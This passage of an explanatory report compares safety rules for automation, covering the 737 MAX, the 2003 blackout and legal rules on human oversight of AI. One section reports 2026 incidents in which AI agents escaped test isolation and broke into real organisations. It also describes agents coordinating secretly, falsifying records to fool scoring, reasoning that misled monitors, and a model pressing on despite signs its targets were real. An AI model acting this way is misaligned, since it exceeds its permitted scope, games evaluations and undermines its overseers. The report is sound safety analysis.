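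Brazilian officials said they learned only after the Lion Air crash that their position was unusual. A list of training topics for one aircraft type is not an international standard, so the duty to notify ICAO of differences did not cover it. Regulators could therefore easily miss that another regulator had reached a different conclusion from the same material.

The FAA defended the omission by arguing that existing procedures for stabilizer faults would deal with MCAS. Boeing likewise maintained that the Lion Air pilots should have been able to handle the emergency whether or not they knew MCAS existed.

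### Would one training rule have saved either aircraft?

If every regulator had copied Brazil, the Lion Air crew would at least have known that software could move the stabilizer while they were flying by hand. They might have connected the repeated movements with the software and, like the previous crew, used the cutout switches. The difference between regulators may therefore have contributed to the first crash.

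Pilots' lack of information about MCAS explains very little about the second crash, of the Ethiopian Airlines flight. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to turn off electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. This was more specific than a general introduction to MCAS. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently moved them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Turning the trim wheel by hand becomes harder as speed rises and as the aircraft gets further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief uses of electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

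A new written procedure is a weak safeguard. After a Helios Airways 737 failed to pressurise and crashed in 2005, the FAA required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recounts that an FAA inspector was later riding with a major American airline's crew when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

By the test used for the two trains, the main fault was the design and the shared assumption behind it. If one bad sensor can make an aircraft's software repeatedly push the nose down, the aircraft is dangerous under the American training rule, the Brazilian one or any other that does not change the software. Most countries relied on the FAA's certification, which in effect made it a common standard, and so they all accepted the same defect. The NTSB worried that the problem might extend further, because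 regulators harmonise their guidance and other manufacturers might have made similar assumptions.

Inconsistent rules on who may fly are a more plausible factor. American airlines must hire pilots with an airline transport licence, which the panel said requires 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let a first officer fly with only a commercial licence. The assumed response did not account for this difference. The Ethiopian first officer had 207 hours on 737s and had held a commercial licence for three months. But the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, and the two Lion Air pilots had more than 5,100 and 4,200. A worldwide 1,500-hour rule might have produced a stronger crew on one of the flights, but four seconds would still have been an unreasonable estimate of how quickly crews would respond.

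### The repair shop, the logbook and the Ethiopian report

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. The first was that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines. Others included the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training.

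Other factors had nothing to do with certification. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and investigators could not establish that the mechanic who installed it had tested it properly. Photographs he supplied as proof showed a different aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out. The captain of the previous day's flight reported some alerts but did not write down the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. According to AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), the investigators also found that the accident crew coordinated poorly.

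A correct calibration, a proper test or a fuller log entry might have prevented the crash. The incomplete log entry is the most frustrating lapse, because the previous crew had already found the remedy. But sensors also fail without anyone's negligence, and another would eventually have given MCAS a false reading, as one did less than five months later.

The Ethiopian investigation led to an open dispute. Its final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS and traced the false reading to electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production. In published comments on the report, the NTSB agreed about MCAS but said that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB thought that the crew had not used electric trim enough or managed engine thrust properly, and that the airline had not prepared its pilots well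 enough after the Lion Air crash. France's investigation bureau, which had also taken part, similarly criticized how the report dealt with the crew's performance.

Both sides had some stake in the outcome. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and its transport ministry was responsible for the investigators. The NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA as its technical advisers, though its 2019 report had been quite critical of both. The NTSB's point about thrust matters because excess speed made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The cause of the sensor failure matters less for the design, because one failed sensor should not have been able to set off the same sequence again, whether a bird or a wiring fault disabled it.

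### Different conditions for flying again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. FAA (2021), a review of the redesigned aircraft, listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once for each high angle of attack, and its commands are limited so that pilots can always counter them by pulling on the column. These changes move the main safeguard from the crew to the machine. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had originally worked hard to avoid.

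American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators evaluated the new software, checklists and training together in September 2020. They then set slightly different conditions:

| Regulator | Cleared the aircraft | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2020 | New software, revised procedures and simulator training |
| Brazil | November 2020 | The same as the United States |
| Canada | January 2021 | Much the same, plus a procedure for silencing a false stick shaker |
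| Europe | January 2021 | Much the same, plus a similar stick-shaker procedure and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some high-precision approaches |

Brazil had once asked more of pilots than the FAA did, but AIN's *Brazil Follows FAA in Lifting 737 Max Grounding* (2020) reports that Brazil later applied exactly the FAA's conditions. Brazil had assigned 20 engineers and pilots to the joint work, so it was not simply deferring to the FAA.

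A false stall warning that shakes the column for an entire flight makes it harder for pilots to think, and the stick-shaker procedure has them silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not adopt the procedure at the time, but in December 2022 Congress required that the MAX fleet get a way to shut off false stall warnings and an additional source of angle-of-attack data. The difference between countries' procedures created little danger, because nobody outside the cockpit has to predict whether a stick shaker is on.

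The revised training covers much of what went wrong. Under ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021), pilots must practise deciding which alert to deal with first when a single malfunction sets off several. At least once every three years, they must also practise handling a runaway stabilizer. They learn to relieve the force on the column with electric trim before using the cutout switches, a sequence that might have saved the Ethiopian flight.

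### What has happened to the four seconds

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to justify how long they assume pilots will take to recognize and react to each failure, and it wanted test pilots to wait that long before intervening.

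Congress acted on part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must now use "realistic" pilot response times in its safety assessment. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The second provision is probably more useful, because someone outside the company must check those assumptions.

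In August 2024 the FAA also issued a broader rule on system safety assessments, which brought its requirements closer to Europe's. An advisory group had recommended such an update in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance".

Neither the law nor the 2024 rule replaces four seconds with another universal figure, and a new one might not be much better, because a pilot may notice a failed engine almost at once but take minutes to understand a false sensor reading. To find a realistic time for a given fault, a manufacturer would have to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator without telling them what was about to fail, and switch on every alarm the fault would cause, neither of which Boeing did when it tested MCAS.

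## Human oversight of AI systems under different rules

Boeing assumed that pilots would step in within four seconds. Laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a similar assumption when they require human oversight, meaning a person's duty and ability to monitor an automated system and to correct or stop it. The rules differ on which systems need oversight and what the person overseeing them must be able to do.

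### Software that recommends a disconnection

Suppose a grid company in the European Union installs software that monitors voltages across a region. When the software predicts a cascade of failures, it recommends disconnecting a district of 40,000 homes to protect the rest. The control-room operator has 60 seconds to approve, or the district stays connected. Checking the recommendation against independent readings takes 75 seconds, so the operator has to approve it unchecked or let the time run out.

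The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the most detailed rule. It counts AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, among other uses. This software probably qualifies, although a supplier might claim the Act's exemption for some systems that only do preparatory work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

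These articles cover authority, information and skill, but not time, the fourth test of an allocation. A court might still decide that nobody can oversee a recommendation "effectively" in 60 seconds if checking it takes 75. The articles also don't specify whether software should wait for approval or act unless someone vetoes it. Legislators were more specific about AI that uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

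The Act originally applied these duties to systems like this one from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the grid company has another year before Article 14 takes effect for such systems.

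The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies only to weapons and excludes cyber operations, so it would not cover software that chose which substation to switch off, even at an air base. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have told United Nations talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. A missile that chose which substation to destroy would normally need that review.

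The British Ministry of Defence's broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and the detailed rules that followed in 2024 cover AI throughout defence, so they would apply if the armed forces ran the software at a base. They require that humans be clearly responsible for AI systems and have defined ways to control them. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or just limits that someone sets in advance. By the same logic, a base commander could decide beforehand which buildings the software may disconnect without anyone supervising it at the time.

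"Meaningful human control" is a standard for autonomous weapons that the British campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

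| Rule | Does it cover the grid software? | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, once the duties apply | Overseers who can understand, override and stop it | Time, and whether silence means yes or no |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, it covers weapons | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | What is appropriate |
| British defence policy | Only in military use | Clear responsibility and defined means of control | Whether anyone must be watching |
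| Meaningful human control | It has no legal force | A person who understands, and a system that responds to human reasons | How to measure either |

These rules rarely conflict because they mostly cover different systems, but none of them sets a minimum time for a decision, which is the more practical problem. The Patriot crew of 2003 would probably fail the campaigners' test, although they would satisfy any rule that required only human approval.

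### Whether adding a person helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations fell short mainly on tasks that involved making a decision. They did relatively better when people were creating something, such as text or images, though far fewer experiments tested that.

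Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can often tell when to overrule the machine, but those who are bad at it do so at the wrong times. Suppose grid software is right 90 times in 100. If an operator corrects five of its ten mistakes but also rejects 12 of its good recommendations, the two together are right 83 times.

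This evidence is dated on the AI side, because the experiments used systems much weaker than today's. It also concerns average accuracy. An overseer meant to prevent a rare disaster might lower average accuracy and still be worth having, but most of these experiments were not designed to measure that benefit.

Newer hospital studies have looked at professionals doing their ordinary work. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. The group screened with software had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings. This approach succeeded by using the machine to decide where human attention should go, rather than asking a person to check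 everything the machine did.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed too, but the drop is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about lost skills.

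### When the better party changes

Many decisions about whether to assign a task to people or machines depend on which is judged to be better at it, and that judgement can quickly go out of date. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou wrote that diagnosis stays with people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

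A hospital might have decided in 2022 that software could suggest a diagnosis but the doctor would always have the final say, because doctors were more accurate. In cases like these, they no longer are. Given the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, some patients may now miss out on a correct diagnosis because the doctor, who is less accurate, still has the final say.

The hospital might still keep the rule. Specialists, not generalists, would normally see the hardest cases, simulated patients don't arrive confused or leave out symptoms, and someone has to examine the patient and take responsibility for the treatment. But these are different reasons, and they support a different rule, perhaps one requiring a doctor who disagrees with the software to order another test before overruling it. A hospital that recorded why it divided decisions between doctors and software as it did would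 at least know when to review that division.

### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of software used in government decisions. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They often can't tell whether the software's advice is good, and they both defer to bad advice and override good advice.

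The second, more troubling step of Green's argument is that requiring oversight does harm if the oversight doesn't work, because the requirement makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer any criticism of the software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official then becomes the moral crumple zone. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would get to review both the justification and the evidence.

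Kroll and colleagues describe a wider form of the same problem, in which organisations follow risk procedures for their own sake, regardless of whether they affect risk.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which designers can change. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The grid operator with 60 seconds lacks access to the facts, which a longer warning or a faster display would provide. Another reply is that people sometimes stop serious harm, as one volunteer did in the summer of 2026 by refusing malicious code from an AI agent.

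Neither reply meets Green's main demand, which is for evidence in advance. Article 14 goes further than many of the policies he criticised, because it places duties on the supplier as well as the operator. But it does not require anyone to test how many operators notice when the grid software is fed bad data.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input. Developers test models' abilities before release, often with some safeguards switched off, and rely on the test environment to keep the models away from real targets.

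In July, agents in a test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

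OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems, all in tests built by the same partner. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate case in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

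### Who was supposed to check the isolation

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular, and reports that neither side knew the connection was open. CyberScoop quotes a statement from Irregular that access was "unintentionally made available". Either company could have tested the connection before the runs began. Anthropic lists that check among several that might have helped, but does not name anyone who was responsible for it.

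The same gap affected other customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also reached real organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

OpenAI ran its own test environment, so a misunderstanding with a partner could not have caused the failure. It had blocked agents' direct access to the internet but let them download software through a shared internal service that was itself connected to the internet. The agents found ways to get out through that service. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that blocking direct access was not enough while agents could reach shared services with other routes to the internet.

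AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, which it describes as common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. As in the hospital case, the division of decisions between people and machines stayed the same while the machine's abilities changed.

Isolation was only part of what went wrong. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, but by September it had changed its view. When researchers reran the most serious incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said it had been a mistake to leave out some training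 exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some training runs at OpenAI had rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods.

All three organisations also describe impossible tasks. OpenAI used a test whose designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

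### Who could stop the run

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, and far more time than the operators in Spain:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
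| 5 July | After the shared service crashes, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

The on-call staff could evidently have recommended a stop on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but they seem to have lacked information. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even in early July, although another team had seen it in May. Authority may also have been unclear, since OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over who can pause or end such activity. However, OpenAI did not find that anyone had wanted to stop the test but lacked the power to.

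All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. By agreement, METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so no independent body has published findings on why nobody stopped the run sooner.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers. Before, a test carried on unless someone decided to stop it. The new default is much safer for a test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time and inconveniences a researcher.

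Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene, but nobody was watching. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. The earliest of the four incidents, in which the model tried to abort its task and could not, happened in January and came to light in August.

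AISI did best at this. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the conduct had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The most serious attempt, to add malicious code to a public software project, failed because a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

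*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. This requirement would not have changed much in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI could already stop its test, though not as quickly as it wanted, and the missing step was the decision to stop it. The bill would also require developers to report serious events, but not those that happen during structured testing.

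### Overseers who depend on the machine's own account

People can't read millions of pages of agents' records, so they use other AI models, which can be misled. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, and when researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In another incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which raised the alarm only because the model had written that it had caused harm.

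METR had the same difficulty. Its three investigators had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them very long, and relied on AI agents whose errors they sometimes took a while to notice. At least 7% of the records also contained actions that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scoring software. Overseers in this position have authority and perhaps time, but they get nearly all their information from machines.

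### Different standards or poor practice?

None of these accounts shows that a conflict between two organisations' rules contributed to an incident. Anthropic and Irregular both meant the tests to be offline but failed to check that they were. AISI had a different standard, which allowed internet access, but its agents never had to work with those of Anthropic and Irregular.

The incidents do show two weaker kinds of inconsistency. OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, which left a gap between the teams that handled each. Both companies also applied looser safeguards in tests than in their products. Anthropic's checks suggest that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says much the same about its own. By the test used for the two trains, that difference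 in safeguards contributed to the incidents. It was also deliberate, because the companies cannot measure how well a model can hack if a filter blocks hacking. Live monitoring and a tested connection would have dealt with most of the danger, even with the looser safeguards.

Clearer instructions would have helped in some cases. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were in bounds, and when researchers added signs that an attack was unauthorised, one model attacked much less often. But OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which method to use, and they wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task.

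### Teams of agents with nobody in charge of safety

When AI agents work in teams, decisions must also be divided among machines. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others, which psychologists have also observed in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

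Letting the agents talk more, whether in group chats or by criticising each other's work, did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Both measures give one agent a decision that the whole team would otherwise share. Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that designers decide deliberately and early how to divide the work seems to apply to software agents as much as to pilots.

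It would be a stretch to explain the Hugging Face attack as a case of agents leaving a problem to somebody else. Nobody had designed them as a team, and many of them worked hard at the wrong thing. They developed their own coordinators and signals for "hold" and "stop", which they used to protect shared tools and avoid getting in each other's way. A safety lead appointed by the same group might have joined in, as more than 90% of the agents already active on the board did.

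A machine acting as safety lead is also useful only if its warnings reach a person who can act on them.

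## Whether common standards would prevent these failures

After Überlingen, the Iberian blackout and the Lake Erie collision, investigators all asked for clearer or more uniform rules. A common standard is one rule adopted by all the organisations or countries whose systems meet. The case for having one depends on five claims:

1. Some failures happen because people or machines that must act together follow different rules.
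2. A common rule would remove the difference that matters.
3. People and machines would follow it.
4. It would be at least as safe as the rules it replaced.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs, including those of changing over.

Überlingen is good evidence for the first claim. The second is less certain, because a vague rule can leave people as divided as two rules would, as happened with the two Japan Airlines crews in 2001. European crews' patchy compliance with TCAS long after ICAO's 2003 amendment is evidence against the third. Most opponents of common standards dispute the fourth claim, and few people on either side calculate the costs in the fifth.

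### The case for keeping differences

A shared rule can spread a mistake. When most countries accepted the 737 MAX on the FAA's word, they also accepted its assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds. Suppose ten countries each write their own rule, and each has a one-in-ten chance of writing a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does is 65%, but there is almost no chance that all ten do. If they share a rule written with the same skill, the chance of a mistake is only 10%, but it would affect all ten. On average, one country has a dangerous rule either way, but with separate rules the others can usually see what went wrong and avoid it.

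The best argument for common rules is that countries working together should write better ones. If pooling their experts halves the chance of a mistake, the average number of countries with a mistaken rule falls from one to one half. Separate rules are also less independent than they look, because regulators copy one another's assumptions. And one amendment can correct a common rule everywhere, but that comes too late to prevent harm if the first sign of the mistake is a crash.

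Local conditions are a stronger reason for standards to differ. The voltage at which a grid becomes unstable depends on nearby demand and generation, so a limit that is safe in one city may be unsafe in another. Countries can deal with much of this by agreeing on a method and letting each place calculate its own limit, perhaps with a common minimum.

Independent regulators can also catch one another's errors, as Brazil might have done with MCAS if regulators had compared their findings sooner. In March 2004, staff at the US nuclear regulator discussed a comparison of German and American fire rules by email (Gallucci, Downs and Weerakkody, 2004). Gallucci pointed to a sentence saying that the German code did not cite manual actions as an alternative means of fire protection, and added, "How interesting." The exchange shows that a foreign rule can easily prompt a useful question, but not whether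 anyone acted on it. Regulators could keep this benefit under a common rule if each still checked the evidence itself.

Finally, variety may let people learn which rule works. *Finnish and Swedish Practices in Nuclear Safety* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 62 people at power plants, authorities and a reactor vendor to get beyond anecdotes about how the two countries differed. According to a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an international team of 20 safety experts suggested that the commission learn from other countries' periodic safety reviews.

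Major accidents are too rare to show which country's rules are safer. If a rule led to one accident every 50 years on average, a country could follow it for about 35 years and still have an even chance of seeing none. Regulators therefore have to learn mostly from near misses, drills and the reasons other countries give for their rules. Keeping different rules in order to compare them adds little risk where the countries' systems never meet, but where they do meet, the differences themselves create danger.

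### Four breakdowns in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the United States responded by making its grid standards compulsory. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some Americans had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

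The blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, in Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional operator, MISO, was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy and 36 other local grids. FirstEnergy's neighbour, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different regional operator, PJM. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes what went wrong in each control room.

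MISO relied on a computer model that combined measurements from across the grid, and on software that used the results to test whether the grid could survive the loss of any line or power station. At about 12:15 the model's results stopped matching the measurements because its data did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the model every five minutes, fixed the problem, forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. At about 14:40 MISO discovered that the trigger was off, but the model failed again because a line in PJM's area had tripped and its status did not reach MISO automatically. The model and the software were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread uncontrollably.

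FirstEnergy's alarm software froze shortly after 14:14. It had no alarm for its own failure, so operators took the silence to mean all was well. Technicians restarted the main computer at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms stayed frozen, and the technicians did not check with the control room. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines touched overgrown trees and tripped.

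By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The operators therefore had about 40 minutes from the first of these trips, far longer than their Spanish counterparts would have in 2025. But they lacked information. AEP had noticed problems on a line the two companies shared and phoned FirstEnergy three times between 14:35 and 15:45, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their outdated screens over what outsiders told them.

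MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for when one of them saw a danger in the other's area. AEP spotted a possible overload at about 15:33 and asked PJM to prepare cuts to the power trades crossing the region. This was a poor remedy, because most of the power on the threatened lines was for FirstEnergy's own customers. At 15:42, cancelling every trade between other companies would have removed only 4% of the load on the line whose loss later set off the cascade.

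### Would a shared voltage limit have helped?

FirstEnergy let its voltage fall to 90% of the nominal level in normal operation, while AEP, PJM and MISO set their minimum at 95% and Ontario's grid operator set 98%. The task force found that 90% was not safe for the Cleveland-Akron area and listed FirstEnergy's voltage criteria among the causes of the blackout. The official findings therefore include a difference in standards, but this does not by itself show that a common limit would have prevented the blackout.

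It is doubtful that a common 95% voltage limit would have prevented the failure. At Star, one of FirstEnergy's key substations, the voltage was still 95.9% just after the first of the three lines tripped, so it would not have breached the limit. Even if it had, the alarms were frozen and would not have alerted operators. The task force also found that just before that trip, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 elements, which rules out low voltage earlier in the day as a direct cause.

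A stricter limit, such as the 95% FirstEnergy's predecessor company had used in the mid-1990s, could have helped by making FirstEnergy plan for larger reserves months beforehand. But 95% may still have been too low, because the voltage at which a heavily loaded grid becomes unstable can rise above it. FirstEnergy needed to study its own area, which it had failed to do properly.

More importantly, these companies already had a common standard. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, had written operating policies for all of them. On voltage, the policies required "acceptable" levels and left each company to define the word. They were just as thin elsewhere:

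| What went wrong | Did organisations' rules or practices differ? | What NERC's policies lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen alarms | Not in a way that mattered | Detailed requirements for testing critical control software |
| Failed grid model | There was a gap in the data shared between regions | A deadline for reporting that a line was out |
| Overgrown trees | Not in a way that mattered | Requirements for cutting back trees |
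| Low voltage limit | Yes | A number |
| Poor coordination between MISO and PJM | There was a gap | Details of what a joint procedure should contain |

NERC found seven violations of its policies but had no power to punish them. Companies did not have to fix the problems its audits found. The task force concluded that clear, compulsory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". This is reasonable, but it mostly supports making standards detailed and enforcing them. A uniform rule that did not cover trees or alarm software would not have solved most of the problem.

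### From voluntary to mandatory rules

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes draft bills that proposed mandatory grid standards as early as 1998. Congress finally required them in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. NERC would write the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would approve them. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 proposed standards and six of eight regional differences, so the common rules allowed some local variation. Companies could face penalties from 18 June 2007, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*.

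There is little evidence that the new rules worked. An early assessment in *The Electricity Journal*, summarised by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010), noted that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had yet happened when an entity was in full compliance. This is a weak test because those three blackouts were 19 years apart on average. Even if the rules did nothing, there was roughly an 87% chance of no similar blackout between June 2007 and March 2010, and about a one-in-three chance of none in two decades. The test is weaker still because it counts only outages under full compliance, and investigators can usually find some violation after a major blackout.

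The energy lawyer Steve Huntoon took a much less favourable view, arguing that mandatory standards had little measurable effect on reliability, could prevent relatively few outages, and brought costs of their own. He has represented large energy companies, which have to pay for compliance, but his suggestion to start from what causes outages and work backwards is sensible. After ten years of mandatory rules, Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* still presented whether the benefits justified the costs as an open question.

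Mandatory standards did not end large outages. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) describes how NERC briefly came under public scrutiny after the cold-weather blackouts of February 2021 in Texas and neighbouring states. Those blackouts had a different cause from the 2003 blackout, so they are weak evidence of whether the rules prevented a repeat of it.

Other things also changed before anyone could be fined. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace its control software. By the final report in 2004, MISO had finished its grid model and put it into full operation. That August, the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004) announced a separate report on steps taken in the first year after the blackout. The law then applied across almost the whole country at once, which left no similar American grid under voluntary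 rules for comparison.

A better test would count the smaller failures that a rule is supposed to prevent, such as power lines tripping when they touch trees, before and after the rule took effect, because these happen often enough to measure. For now, the best argument for making standards mandatory is the industry's earlier record. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the task force found that the causes of the 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of previous outages, and NERC had no effective way to make sure that anyone acted on the lessons.

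### How long a reactor can wait for its operator

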